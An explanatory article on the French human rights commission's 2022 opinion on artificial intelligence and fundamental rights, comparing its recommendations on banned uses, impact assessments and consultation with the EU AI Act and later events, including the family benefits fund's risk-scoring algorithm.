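# The 2022 opinion of France's human rights commission (CNCDH) on artificial intelligence and fundamental rights

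## How the opinion was prepared and what it contains

France's national human rights institution, the Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH), unanimously adopted its *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* on 7 April 2022. The opinion (reference A-2022-6) has 86 numbered paragraphs and 19 recommendations. It asks the French authorities to work for a ban on some uses of artificial intelligence (AI), such as social scoring, and for binding safeguards on the rest. At the time, the European Union was negotiating the AI Act, a regulation the European Commission had proposed in April 2021.

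### The CNCDH and the standing of its opinions

The jurist René Cassin prompted the creation of the CNCDH in 1947. Most of its 64 members are individual experts or representatives of associations and trade unions. It holds an "A" accreditation from the United Nations, the top grade for national human rights institutions. A 2007 law reaffirmed its independence, but the prime minister appoints its members. In *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés*, Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz (2026) class it among the bodies that call themselves independent but are not on the official list of independent authorities that Parliament drew up in 2017.

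Its opinions are advice. They bind neither the government nor Parliament, and the CNCDH cannot punish anyone for ignoring them.

According to the CNCDH's *Rapport de mandature 2019–2022* (2022), a sub-committee prepares each opinion under a rapporteur, and a working group hears outside witnesses. The full assembly, which meets about once a month, debates and amends the draft and adopts it by majority. The CNCDH then sends the text to the ministries and members of parliament concerned and publishes it in the Official Journal, where the opinion on AI appeared on 17 April 2022 as text no. 99. Finally, it discusses the opinion with ministers and members of parliament, but the procedure includes no formal government reply. The published opinion on AI does not name its rapporteur.

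### Why the CNCDH took up AI

In the French original, *Avis relatif à l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022), the CNCDH states that it took up the question on its own initiative (*s'est auto-saisie*). The Observatoire IA Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Chronologie des principales actions des autorités publiques françaises sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2022) lists five years of earlier French reports. In December 2017 the data protection authority, the CNIL, proposed two founding principles: algorithms should be loyal to their users, and everyone involved, from designers to citizens, should keep questioning the algorithms. Its practical recommendations included ethics training, a national platform for auditing algorithms and ethics committees inside companies. In March 2018 the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani delivered a report to the government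 whose recommendations included an AI ethics committee. In November 2021 the state launched the second phase of its national AI strategy, with planned funding of €2.22 billion over five years.

The CNCDH found that the aims of existing ethical texts largely coincided with human rights, but objected that the texts depended on companies' goodwill and placed no obligations on states. Its two examples, both from autumn 2021, were the *Recommandation sur l'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle* from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, and an ethics guide from Numeum, the main trade body of French digital companies.

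The CNCDH considered existing law binding but too narrow. The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, covers only personal data, and many AI systems use data that don't identify anyone. Discrimination law protects people on listed grounds, but an algorithm can sort them into groups that legislators never considered. The CNCDH borrowed an example from the CNIL: dog owners in the Paris region, aged 35 to 40, who exercise at least twice a week. An insurer could charge this group a different price for health cover, and neither owning a dog nor exercising is a protected characteristic. The gap in discrimination law is harder to dispute than the gap in data protection. The latter is probably narrower than the CNCDH suggested, because the GDPR applies again once a company uses a group profile to make a decision about an identifiable person.

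### Who was heard

The list of people heard has 30 entries and names 36 people. That is a lot of hearings for one CNCDH opinion. The commission counted nearly 400 hearings for its whole 2019–2022 term, during which it produced more than 40 opinions and several longer reports.

| Group | People | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 16 | Six in computing or robotics, at least five in law, others in fields such as philosophy of science |
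| Public authorities and Parliament | 6 | The CNIL; two staff of the Defender of Rights, the authority for complaints about discrimination and public services; the AI coordinator of the gendarmerie; the coordinator of the national AI strategy; Cédric Villani |
| Industry | 4 | Numeum |
| Trade unions | 3 | The CGT's branch for engineers, managers and technicians |
| National ethics committees | 2 | The pilot committee on digital ethics and the older National Ethics Advisory Committee |
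| International organisations | 2 | The UN human rights office; a French magistrate on secondment to the Council of Europe |
| Associations | 2 | La Quadrature du Net (digital rights) and ATD Fourth World (poverty) |
| Private legal practice | 1 | A lawyer specialising in corporate integrity |

Researchers dominate the list of people the CNCDH heard. Numeum alone represented companies, and no AI developer appeared in its own name. Thales, the one large technology firm on the list, is there because a CGT representative worked in the union's branch at the company. The tax and social security administrations are missing, although the CNCDH uses fraud detection in both fields as an example of AI that needs an assessment before use. The gendarmerie was the only operational service heard among those that would have to carry out such assessments. The CNCDH therefore received more advice on what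 the duties should be than on what it would take to perform them.

People subject to automated decisions also had little representation among the witnesses. ATD Fourth World sent one person, although the CNCDH insists in the opinion on including the most marginalised in thinking about AI. The commission's membership partly makes up for this, since its assembly includes ATD Fourth World and associations working with disabled people and migrants. The CGT and the Defender of Rights are also members, so they gave evidence to a body they belong to. The employers' federation MEDEF is a member but was not a witness. The assembly's unanimous vote carries some weight because both the CGT and MEDEF have seats, though the published text gives no attendance figures.

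### How the text is built

The opinion has an introduction with three general recommendations, followed by two parts. The first part, "Red lines", covers uses that the CNCDH would ban or restrict (Recommendations 4 to 8). The second covers safeguards for uses that remain legal. Recommendations 9 to 14 concern the system as a whole: an impact assessment before use, consultation, continuing supervision, and public training and debate. Recommendations 15 to 19 concern individual decisions and the rights of the people they affect.

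Both parts rely on the test that French and European courts apply to any restriction on a freedom, which is whether it is suitable for its purpose, necessary, and proportionate. The CNCDH criticises the European Commission for giving too little indication of how it chose the uses to prohibit, and proposes this test as the method. It also makes the test central to the impact assessment. On this view, a use should be banned if it fails the test so badly that no organisation should be left to assess it case by case.

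The opinion follows the 2021 proposal for the AI Act in calling the organisation that operates an AI system its "user". The final Act calls it the "deployer". In Recommendation 16, however, "users" are individuals, such as people reading a social media feed. The CNCDH's English translation is also imprecise in places. Paragraph 6 regrets that no comprehensive legal framework exists to "stem its flow", which could suggest that the aim is to hold back AI itself. The French text uses *débordements*, meaning excesses.

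### Recommendation 1: replacing the term "artificial intelligence"

The opinion begins by criticising the terms "artificial intelligence", "neural networks" and "deep learning" for describing software as if it were a person or a brain. The CNCDH believes this confuses people about what the systems can do and makes them either too reluctant or too trusting. It recommends that public institutions use a more neutral term, such as "Algorithmic Decision Support System", and would like the media to do the same. The rest of the opinion still uses "AI" for convenience.

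There is a reasonable case for the change to "algorithmic decision support". Much of the CNCDH's concern is with administrative uses, such as software that ranks benefit claimants for inspection, helps a manager assess staff or suggests a sum to a judge. "Decision support" describes these well and makes clear that officials still make the decision. "Algorithmic" also covers systems that involve no machine learning. The CNCDH distinguishes symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit instructions and the result is predictable, from newer connectionist AI, in which they write a learning algorithm and the computer infers rules from data. Someone refused a university place needs an explanation much the same in either case. French administrative law already uses the term "algorithmic processing", as does the CNCDH in its recommendations on individual rights.

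The case against using the proposed term as a general replacement seems stronger, because the term was too narrow even in 2022. The European Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI systems by outputs that included content as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions, and the CNCDH discusses chatbots, deepfakes and companion robots for the elderly. None of these supports a decision in any ordinary sense; a chatbot that drafts a letter, for example, produces text. An AI agent can also act, such as by booking a flight or sending an email, without a person deciding each step. Such products reached the mass market after the opinion, and the term fits them worst.

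The term can also mislead in the direction the CNCDH fears. If staff approve nearly everything the software proposes, calling it "support" overstates human control. The CNCDH's remark that these systems are above all a matter of mathematics can mislead in a similar way. Two paragraphs later, the CNCDH explains that the designers of some deep learning systems cannot tell how the machine reached its results. That is a good reason to regulate these systems, and a plainer name does not convey it. The recommendation rests on a psychological effect for which the CNCDH cites no study.

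Other institutions kept the term "artificial intelligence". A week earlier the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, had adopted *Intelligence artificielle et action publique* (2022), a study for the prime minister. Its first chapter is also about finding a common and intelligible language, but one for discussing "artificial intelligence". The AI Act has the term in its title. The CNCDH itself still wrote of "systèmes d'intelligence artificielle" in June 2026, in an opinion on the design of digital services. It again criticised the humanising of AI there, this time as one of the things that make such services addictive.

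### Recommendations 2 and 3, and the law that followed

In Recommendation 2, the CNCDH called for the proposed EU regulation to be strengthened into a binding framework that guarantees effective respect for fundamental rights. EU regulations are binding by nature, so the key word is "effective". The CNCDH saw the proposal as a necessary first step, but one that placed most duties on suppliers of high-risk systems and few on the organisations using them. It accepted labels and certification as a supplement, provided a regulator supervised them.

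In the second half, the CNCDH asked for a treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU. It called this treaty a "Convention 108+ on AI", after the Council's data protection treaty, Convention 108. Convention 108 opened for signature in 1981 and was the first binding international instrument on data protection. "108+" is the version amended in 2018.

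Recommendation 3 asks for a "human rights-based approach" in the reforms under way. The CNCDH uses this term to mean that people, including the most marginalised, should be able to define their own needs. This is too general on its own to check against any law, and becomes concrete only later in the opinion, when the CNCDH asks organisations to consult the people affected before adopting a system.

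In its press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022), the CNCDH addressed all 19 recommendations to France, so that France would contribute to an ambitious legal framework. France was well placed to do so because it held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the first half of 2022 and was chairing the member states' talks on the proposal. The trade publication ActuIA (2022) reported that the previous presidency, Slovenia, had circulated a compromise text in December 2021 and that the CNCDH fully agreed with it. In the opinion itself, the CNCDH criticizes the Commission's original draft. According to *Négociations sur le futur règlement sur l'IA* (2023), a notice dated 5 December 2023, the CNCDH and the Defender of Rights were still arguing for fundamental rights and non-discrimination law as the EU institutions held their final talks.

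The EU adopted the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and the first duties for providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The 2024 text set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the rest, including the duties for high-risk systems in listed areas such as employment and policing. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those high-risk duties, so the 2024 dates for them may no longer be right. Its package of amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, would postpone them until December 2027 at the latest, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products.

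The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on artificial intelligence and human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature on 5 September 2024. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states, and was not in force on 25 June 2026. In form, it is the treaty the CNCDH wanted, but it is weaker in one respect than its model, Convention 108. That convention covers both the public and private sectors, whereas the AI convention lets each state choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or to regulate them by other measures. A Council of Europe committee has since written a handbook to supplement the AI convention, the *Manuel sur les droits humains et l'intelligence artificielle*, which draws on the organisation's older human rights treaties.

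### Later work by the CNCDH

The CNCDH presented the 2022 opinion as a general framework and promised more detailed ones, naming health, education, employment and justice as the fields it most wanted to examine. Its two AI-related texts of 2026, the June opinion on digital services and a declaration of 10 November on autonomous weapons, cover other fields. In the declaration, the CNCDH (2026) calls on France to press for a new protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts particular types of arms. The protocol would regulate autonomous weapons systems and bind the states that join it, and the CNCDH makes recommendations on its content.

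## Uses of AI the opinion would ban or restrict

### The three-part test

In paragraph 25, the CNCDH defines the three parts of its test. An infringement of a freedom must be appropriate, meaning relevant to a legitimate objective. It must be necessary, which means that it goes no further than the objective requires and that no less harmful means would do. It must also be proportionate, so that the burden it creates is not excessive for the result. (The English translation has "workload" where "burden" would make more sense.)

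Suppose the police want to scan every face in a railway station to find a kidnapped child. The scan is appropriate only if they have a usable photograph and the software can match it. It is necessary only if officers could not find the child as well by other means, such as asking staff and watching the exits. The last step is to weigh the child's safety against the privacy of thousands of travellers, and people who agree on the facts can still disagree about how to weigh them.

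The CNCDH complained that the European Commission had not shown how it chose its bans. This was only partly fair, because the Commission did give reasons for each one. In *AI Act proposal*, a presentation to national delegations, Commission official Gross (2021) listed the rights that each ban protected and explained that the Commission had kept the bans narrow to avoid hindering innovation. He did not give a procedure for deciding whether some other use belonged on the list. The CNCDH's three-step test is such a procedure, although the CNCDH does not take its own proposed bans through the steps one by one.

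The European Commission now has to review the list of prohibitions every year. Its 2026 report sets out a methodology, according to a summary on a Portuguese government site, *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*.

### Manipulative interfaces (Recommendation 4)

In 2021, the European Commission proposed banning AI systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause physical or psychological harm. It also proposed banning systems that exploit a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability.

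The CNCDH found the word "subliminal" too vague to define the ban's scope. On some readings, the ban could cover much of ordinary web design, such as a label calling a product "popular" or a cookie banner that makes refusing harder than accepting. The commission was more concerned about "augmented dark patterns", in which an algorithm tracks a person's reactions and adapts the interface to exploit their weaknesses.

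The opinion recommended banning choice interfaces whose purpose or effect is to manipulate users to their detriment by exploiting their vulnerabilities. This is wider than the 2021 proposal because a manipulative effect is enough without intention, and the detriment can be purely financial. Gross read the proposal as requiring an intention to distort behaviour, but he thought it covered some dark patterns, such as a video game that reacts to players in real time and keeps them playing until they lose sleep.

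The current Article 5, as reproduced in *Chapter II* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, is closer to the recommendation. It covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, and applies where distorting behaviour is "the objective, or the effect". It also protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation. The harm no longer has to be physical or psychological, but it has to be significant. A website that manipulates a customer into a slightly worse phone contract would probably fall under Recommendation 4 but not Article 5.

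Many manipulative interfaces do not use AI, so the AI Act does not cover them. However, the EU's Digital Services Act of October 2022 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. The CNCDH had supported members of the European Parliament who wanted such a rule for very large platforms.

### Social scoring (Recommendation 5)

Social scoring means rating people over time on their social behaviour or personality. The 2021 proposal banned it only when public authorities did it or had it done for them. The score also had to lead to bad treatment that was either in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. One of Gross's examples was a social security office that suspects people of housing benefit fraud mainly because they use little water.

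Gross justified limiting the ban to public authorities by citing their power over people, their monopoly on certain tasks and the fact that people cannot avoid them. The CNCDH replied that private companies such as social networks also process large amounts of personal data and can use it to score people. Like the European data protection authorities, it wanted the ban to cover everyone. The CNCDH's argument seems stronger, because few people can avoid banks and insurers either.

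The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), dated 29 November, extended the ban on social scoring to private actors more than four months before the CNCDH adopted its opinion. The final Act does not limit the ban to public authorities either, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 31* refers to scoring "by public or private actors".

In Recommendation 5, the CNCDH asks for a ban on "any type of social scoring". Taken literally, that might include a bank's estimate of whether a customer will repay a loan. Genicot points out in *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* that public and private bodies in Europe already score people in many contexts. The CNCDH probably did not mean to ban all of this, since it objected only to who the proposed ban covered. The Act keeps the two conditions about results, so a lender could probably still score applicants on their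 repayment history but probably could not mark them down for their friends on social media.

No regulator has yet settled such cases. About a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

### Remote biometric identification (Recommendation 6)

The opinion and the law differ most on live biometric identification. The 2021 proposal banned its use by law enforcement in places open to the public, with three exceptions that each member state could choose to adopt. Except in urgent cases, a judge or independent authority would have to approve each use in advance.

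| | 2021 proposal | Recommendation 6 | AI Act in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose use it bans | Law enforcement | Anyone's | Law enforcement |
| Live or from recordings | Live only | Both | Live only |
| Exception for victims | Specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | None | Victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; missing persons |
| Exception for threats | Imminent threat to life or safety, or of a terrorist attack | Serious and imminent threat to life or safety, or to sites of vital importance | Imminent threat to life or safety; present or foreseeable terrorist threat |
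| Exception for suspects | More than thirty kinds of offence, with a maximum sentence of at least three years | None | Offences listed in Annex II, with a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The CNCDH shared the European Commission's concern that live identification makes people feel constantly watched and discourages them from assembling. It argued that identification from recordings discourages them just as much. Someone deciding whether to join a demonstration cares whether the police will be able to identify them, and it makes little difference whether that happens live or the following week.

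Gross said the Commission treats live identification differently because it has an immediate impact and leaves little opportunity to check or correct a match. That is a good reason to worry more about errors in live systems, since a false match can lead officers to stop the wrong person within minutes. But the CNCDH's argument about the freedom to protest still holds, because checking a match does not help a demonstrator whom the software has identified correctly.

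The CNCDH objected that the exception for suspects was too broad. The proposal took its list of offences from the European arrest warrant, the EU's fast-track extradition procedure, and the list includes fraud, corruption and forging administrative documents. The CNCDH thought that so many offences weakened the ban. Cameras have to scan everyone who passes to find one suspect, so a longer list gives the police more occasions to scan the public. The CNCDH did not mention that the offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. That requirement would not have changed much, as ordinary fraud carries up to five years in France.

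The European Commission's proposal expressly included prevention in its definition of "law enforcement". The CNCDH misread this in another of its objections, believing that the proposal left police free to use live identification to prevent offences, as opposed to investigating them.

The opinion is also inconsistent about victims. In paragraph 24, the CNCDH accepts an exception for targeted searches for potential victims of crime. Recommendation 6 omits this exception and allows only the prevention of serious and imminent threats. That wording would usually cover a kidnapped child, but it might not cover an adult whom traffickers took months ago. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, but the recommendation is the part officials are most likely to read.

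The final Act moved closer to the CNCDH's position on suspects. Annex II is roughly half as long as the arrest warrant list and omits fraud and corruption, and police may use live identification only to confirm the identity of a specifically targeted person. The CNCDH wanted a ban on identification from recordings, but the Act classes it as high-risk instead. The duties for high-risk biometric systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July 2026 amendments.

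### The case for police use, and French practice

By 2021 the debate had two camps. The Greens and campaigners such as Reclaim Your Face wanted a total ban on facial recognition in public spaces. The other camp believed that, under strict safeguards, the technology had "a lot to offer as a tool for enhancing public security", a phrase quoted in the European Law Blog's *Pre-Market Requirements, Prior Authorisation and Lex Specialis* (2021). Gross's examples for the exceptions were a kidnapped child and a football match facing a credible terrorist threat, where cameras might identify the attackers before they got in.

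The CNCDH accepts both kinds of use in paragraph 24, so these examples are not objections to its position. Its position is harder to defend for recordings. Gross mentioned the analysis of selected footage to identify offenders after the G20 summit in Hamburg. Police officers may already look through such footage by eye, and software does the same work faster. Under Recommendation 6, detectives could not use facial recognition on station footage to identify a murderer once the immediate danger had passed. The CNCDH does not discuss this drawback. It could have proposed a narrow exception for the most serious crimes, with a judge's approval, and still have kept the police from identifying a whole crowd of demonstrators.

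Governments wanted to give the police more latitude. The Council of the European Union's compromise text slightly extended the list of purposes for live identification and expressly excluded national security from the regulation. This makes ActuIA's report that the CNCDH fully agreed with the text hard to believe, at least on biometrics. France appears to have been among the governments pushing hardest for this latitude. Investigate Europe, a journalists' group, reported in January 2025 that French negotiators had sought wide exemptions for police and national security. The CNCDH had addressed its opinion to the French authorities, who seem to have argued for the opposite on this subject.

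A French law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics allowed a trial until 31 March 2025 of software that analyses images from surveillance cameras and drones at large events. The software is designed to detect situations such as an abandoned bag or an unusual crowd movement, and the law forbids the use of facial recognition or any other biometric identification in the trial. In 2025 Parliament voted to extend the trial until 2027, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little connection with the transport security bill that contained it. The government then included an extension to the end of 2027 in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics.

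Neither Recommendation 6 nor the AI Act's ban on live identification covers this software, because it does not identify anyone. The CNCDH mentioned similar software, which detects suspicious behaviour on surveillance cameras, in the part of its 2022 opinion on impact assessments. This suggests that it thought such software should be assessed before use rather than banned outright.

The CNCDH adopted an opinion on the surveillance of public space on 20 June 2024, five weeks before the Games opened, and another in October 2025 on freedoms during major events. In its January 2026 declaration, *Pour l'État de droit*, it worried about the growth of surveillance technology after the Games and criticised the way measures designed for a particular crisis become permanent. Its example was the Covid-19 pandemic, but an Olympic experiment that the government keeps trying to prolong raises the same concern.

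### AI in court (Recommendation 7)

The 2021 proposal treated justice as a high-risk area but did not ban AI in the courts. The CNCDH placed the subject under a heading on uses the ban should be extended to cover.

The opinion's main example is COMPAS, a program that several US states use to estimate whether an offender will commit another crime. The private company that designed it can keep its method a trade secret. The CNCDH concluded that neither the judge nor the parties can understand exactly how the program reaches a score, and that this undermines the right to a defence. It cited *State v. Loomis*, in which a man challenged his sentence because the judge had seen his COMPAS score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in July 2016. It held that judges may consider such a score even though the method is secret, as long as the score does not determine the sentence and the judges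 receive a written warning about its limits.

French law is already stricter on court decisions than the GDPR, which only restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing. Under Article 47 of the Data Protection Act of 1978, no court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. A French judge therefore could not use a score produced by such processing, even as one factor among several.

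The CNCDH also objected to judges using machine learning for other tasks, such as calculating compensation for an injury. It argued that judges are so overworked that they would adopt the software's figure almost every time, even if they understood how it worked and had training against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. It added that litigants might doubt the judge's impartiality, and European case law requires judges to appear impartial as well as be so. The CNCDH could accept a tool for calculating compensation if it didn't use machine learning, which the commission considered too opaque.

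The French Ministry of Justice had just abandoned a tool of this kind. It ended its DataJust experiment early, in January 2022, after finding that assessing a bodily injury involved too many criteria and that studying and preventing bias would take too many resources. This is evidence that such tools are hard to build well, but it does not show that a good one would violate anyone's rights.

Recommendation 7 only calls for "continuing and deepening reflection" on AI in judicial proceedings. The CNCDH had already said that courts could not use machine learning to assess compensation, and it could have recommended banning this use.

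Article 5 still contains no general ban on AI in court, but it bans systems that predict whether someone will commit an offence "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. COMPAS would probably fall outside this ban because it also uses a person's criminal record. In France, Article 47 remains the stronger protection.

### Emotion recognition (Recommendation 8)

The CNCDH wanted to ban emotion recognition, whereas the European Commission had proposed in 2021 mainly that people should know when a system was being used to infer their emotions. The CNCDH argued that the technology rests on the doubtful premise that faces or body language reveal what people feel, and it quoted a Council of Europe committee which had found no solid scientific evidence for this. If the premise is wrong, better software would not help, because a system could recognise every frown and still be unable to tell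 anger from concentration.

The CNCDH would exempt uses that aim to strengthen people's independence or the effectiveness of their rights. Its examples are learning activities for disabled people and companion robots for the elderly. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the scientific objection, since software that misreads job applicants will misread elderly people too. The CNCDH partly acknowledges this when it allows these uses "despite" the technology's approximations.

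The exception makes more sense if the concern is what happens when the software is wrong. A pupil can ignore a learning game that wrongly classifies them as bored, but a rejected applicant may never learn what the software inferred. The CNCDH introduces the subject as emotion recognition "in support of a selection process", and a ban limited to that use would have been easier to defend. As written, the exception depends heavily on what a manufacturer says its product is for. One of Gross's examples of harmful manipulation was a care robot that pressures old people into following their daily routine, and its maker could easily describe it as promoting independence.

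The Act bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover shops, police forces or border authorities, so it is much narrower than Recommendation 8. In schools, however, the Act is stricter. A learning aid that infers a disabled pupil's emotions would fit the CNCDH's exception, but the Act would prohibit it unless it had a medical or safety purpose.

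### Later demands: the 2023 joint statement and sexual deepfakes

The CNCDH asked for more bans as the negotiations ended. On 20 November 2023 it joined about 60 national human rights and equality bodies in a statement to the EU institutions. According to *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023), the signatories wanted to prohibit biometric identification in public space, biometric categorisation, emotion recognition and predictive policing. The 2022 opinion made no recommendation on predictive policing. The Act partially bans each of these uses. For instance, it prohibits using biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions or sexual orientation, but does not prohibit all biometric categorisation.

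In 2026 the CNCDH addressed sexual deepfakes, realistic fake images that show real people naked or in sexual acts. Users of Grok, the AI assistant on the platform X, had produced many of them. In March, the Council and the European Parliament each proposed a ban as part of the Digital Omnibus amendments to the AI Act. On 23 April, five days before a negotiating session, the CNCDH supported a ban and made four demands in its *Projet de prohibition des deepfakes sexuels au niveau de l'UE* (2026).

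The new bans, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), have applied since 2 December 2026. They match the four demands to different degrees:

- **Sexual content involving minors.** The CNCDH wanted a general ban on generating it with AI. The regulation bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material.
- **General-purpose generators.** The CNCDH did not want the ban to stop at apps made for this purpose, and asked that all providers take effective measures to protect minors. The regulation also covers any system that can foreseeably produce such material and lacks adequate safeguards. It applies the same rule to deepfakes of adults, so it goes further than the CNCDH asked.
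- **Consent of adults.** The CNCDH wanted providers of these apps to obtain the depicted person's explicit consent in advance, both to creating the image and to distributing it. The regulation requires consent to creation only. Its preamble adds that apps intended for such content should have reliable means of collecting consent.
- **Invented children.** The CNCDH wanted the ban to include images of children who do not exist, with an exception for clearly artistic or educational works. The preamble refers to wholly synthetic material. There is no express artistic or educational exception for child sexual abuse material, only one for defences that national law recognises, such as police work.

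The bans apply to providers and deployers, but the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal purposes. A teenager who makes a deepfake of a classmate at home therefore falls under criminal law, while the company that supplied the app without safeguards breaches the AI Act.

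## Duties of organisations that use AI, and who checks them

### The objection to a list of high-risk systems

The safeguards in the 2021 proposal depended mainly on its list of high-risk systems. The European Commission could extend the list, but the CNCDH pointed out that this could take six months and that the European Parliament or the Council could oppose it.

The CNCDH thought such a list would always lag behind the technology. It added that machine learning systems can develop in ways their designers did not intend, so some risks appear only once a system is in use. It gave the example of a Microsoft chatbot launched in 2016, which soon began posting racist messages on social media because malicious users had been interacting with it.

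The CNCDH's main objection, that deployers (the organisations that use AI) had too few duties, is also its most convincing. The maker of a recruitment program cannot know which jobs a customer will use it to fill, or whether anyone at the company will review the rejected applications. The final EU AI Act keeps the list of high-risk uses, which the European Commission must review every year, but gives deployers more duties than the proposal did.

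### An example: scoring benefit claimants

The CNCDH's recommendations would apply to social security, one of its own examples. Since 2010, France's national family benefits fund, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (Cnaf), has used an algorithm to give each household a risk score and decide whose files to check. The Defender of Rights had already warned in 2017 that such targeting could discriminate.

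Campaigners obtained the source code of older versions of the algorithm and published it in 2023. Low income, unemployment and receipt of the minimum income benefit each raised a household's score. In October 2024, fifteen organisations challenged the algorithm before the Conseil d'État, and ten more joined them in January 2026. The fund began using a new model that month and published its code on 15 January. Five days later it was still arguing in court that the current code should stay secret, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights association leading the case.

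The claimants want the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 20 January, the trade union federation Solidaires (2026) reported that written arguments would close at the end of the month and that the claimants expected a hearing in the spring. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has ruled since.

### The impact assessment (Recommendation 9)

The CNCDH wanted every deployer to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to estimate how likely and how severe any risks are.

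The assessment starts with the score's purpose, which Cnaf says is to direct checks to the files most likely to contain large overpayments. This is different from detecting fraud, because an overpayment can result from an honest mistake. People whose income changes every month have more to declare and more chances to get it wrong. A model designed to find overpayments will therefore probably flag poor households even if they are as honest as everyone else.

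The deployer then identifies the rights at stake. For the fund, these include non-discrimination, privacy and access to social benefits.

The next test is necessity, suitability and proportionality. On necessity, the CNCDH asks whether the task needs AI and what AI would add to the existing method. The fund has other ways to choose files. Cnaf (2026) explains that local offices also check a file when their computer system or a member of staff finds an inconsistency, or when a partner organisation reports one. The fund could choose the remaining files at random, as some members of the Assemblée nationale proposed in an amendment. Under their proposal, checks would ignore family situation, income and benefits received unless there were signs of fraud.

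The fund's own ethics advisers raised the same alternative. Notes from a November 2025 working group, published by Cnaf (2025), state that a debate on random checks will be hard to avoid. They add that since 2017 the Council of Europe has encouraged abandoning targeting models, so any fund that keeps one needs a very rigorous justification.

Such a justification would have to show how much more overpayment inspectors find in files chosen by score than in files chosen at random. Cnaf reports 29.2 million checks in 2025 and €508.8 million of detected fraud, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but these totals don't measure that difference because they cover checks of every kind.

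The score is suitable only if high-scoring files do contain larger overpayments. The CNCDH also wants deployers to explain their choice of settings. For example, the fund would have to justify the minimum overpayment the model is set to detect.

A score could pass both these steps and still be disproportionate. The fund would have to weigh the money it recovers against the burden on the people it checks, some of whom it may check repeatedly. The CNCDH includes environmental impact in this step, though it probably matters little for a scoring model like this.

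Finally, the deployer sets out how it will monitor the system and reduce the risks. The fund could check a random sample of files alongside those with high scores to see whether the score works and whom it singles out. It could also remove a criterion that does more harm than good.

### Consultation at three levels of risk (Recommendation 10)

The result of the assessment determines whom the deployer must consult before deciding to use the system. In paragraph 45, the CNCDH suggests three levels:

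- **High**, for all processing that affects people's rights. The deployer consults everyone concerned, including staff representatives and associations of service users or consumers, and makes sure that associations of disadvantaged people take part.
- **Moderate**, for processing that does not directly affect people's rights. The same consultation is optional, but the people affected or their representatives can ask for it.
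- **Low.** The deployer provides the assessment to affected people or their representatives on request.

A system that scores benefit claimants belongs at the high level. The moderate level is harder to apply. The CNCDH's example is software for managing leave, but paid leave is a right, and software that wrongly refuses it affects that right directly. In Recommendation 10, the CNCDH leaves out the three levels and asks only for "appropriate procedures". Deployers also grade their own systems, so a deployer that wants to avoid a consultation has a reason to find little risk.

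Cnaf has set up an ethics committee close to what the CNCDH wanted. Cnaf says the committee includes associations of benefit claimants, Cnaf board members, outside experts, and representatives of the national and local funds. In October 2025, the committee agreed that its minutes should in future record any differences of opinion (Cnaf, 2025).

The CNCDH wanted consultation to take place before the decision to use a system. The working group met in November 2025, about two months before the new model's launch, and discussed which indicators to monitor afterwards. By then it would have been difficult to persuade the fund to drop the model, whatever the members thought of random checks.

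### Continuing checks and discrimination by proxy (Recommendation 11)

The CNCDH wanted deployers to check periodically whether the risks they had identified had materialised and whether new ones had appeared. If the assessment finds a significant risk, the deployer should run tests and surveys with the people concerned, including those affected. Companies should involve staff representatives, particularly those on the works council. If there is no significant risk, the deployer can do the checks alone.

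Discrimination is the CNCDH's main concern in these checks. A model trained on a company's past recruitment can reproduce the recruiters' prejudices. Face recognition software trained mostly on photographs of white people makes more mistakes with black people, and the police may question them as a result.

Discrimination by proxy occurs when an algorithm uses a permitted criterion that is closely linked to a prohibited one. The CNCDH gives the example of a dietary habit that indicates someone's religion. A person refused a service usually cannot tell that this has happened, because the pattern appears only when someone compares groups.

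The family benefits fund's use of lone parenthood raises this problem, because most lone parents are women. In their reply to the fund, the claimants led by La Quadrature du Net go further and call the targeting of lone-parent families direct sex discrimination. In EU law, an organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, but it has far fewer ways to justify direct discrimination.

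According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), an internal study by the fund in 2025 found that the algorithm had discriminatory effects. If so, the fund did the kind of check the CNCDH recommended, and the check detected the discrimination. But the claimants had to obtain the study themselves before they could give it to the court. Recommendation 11 would have been stronger if it had required deployers to publish their findings and to stop using systems that discriminate.

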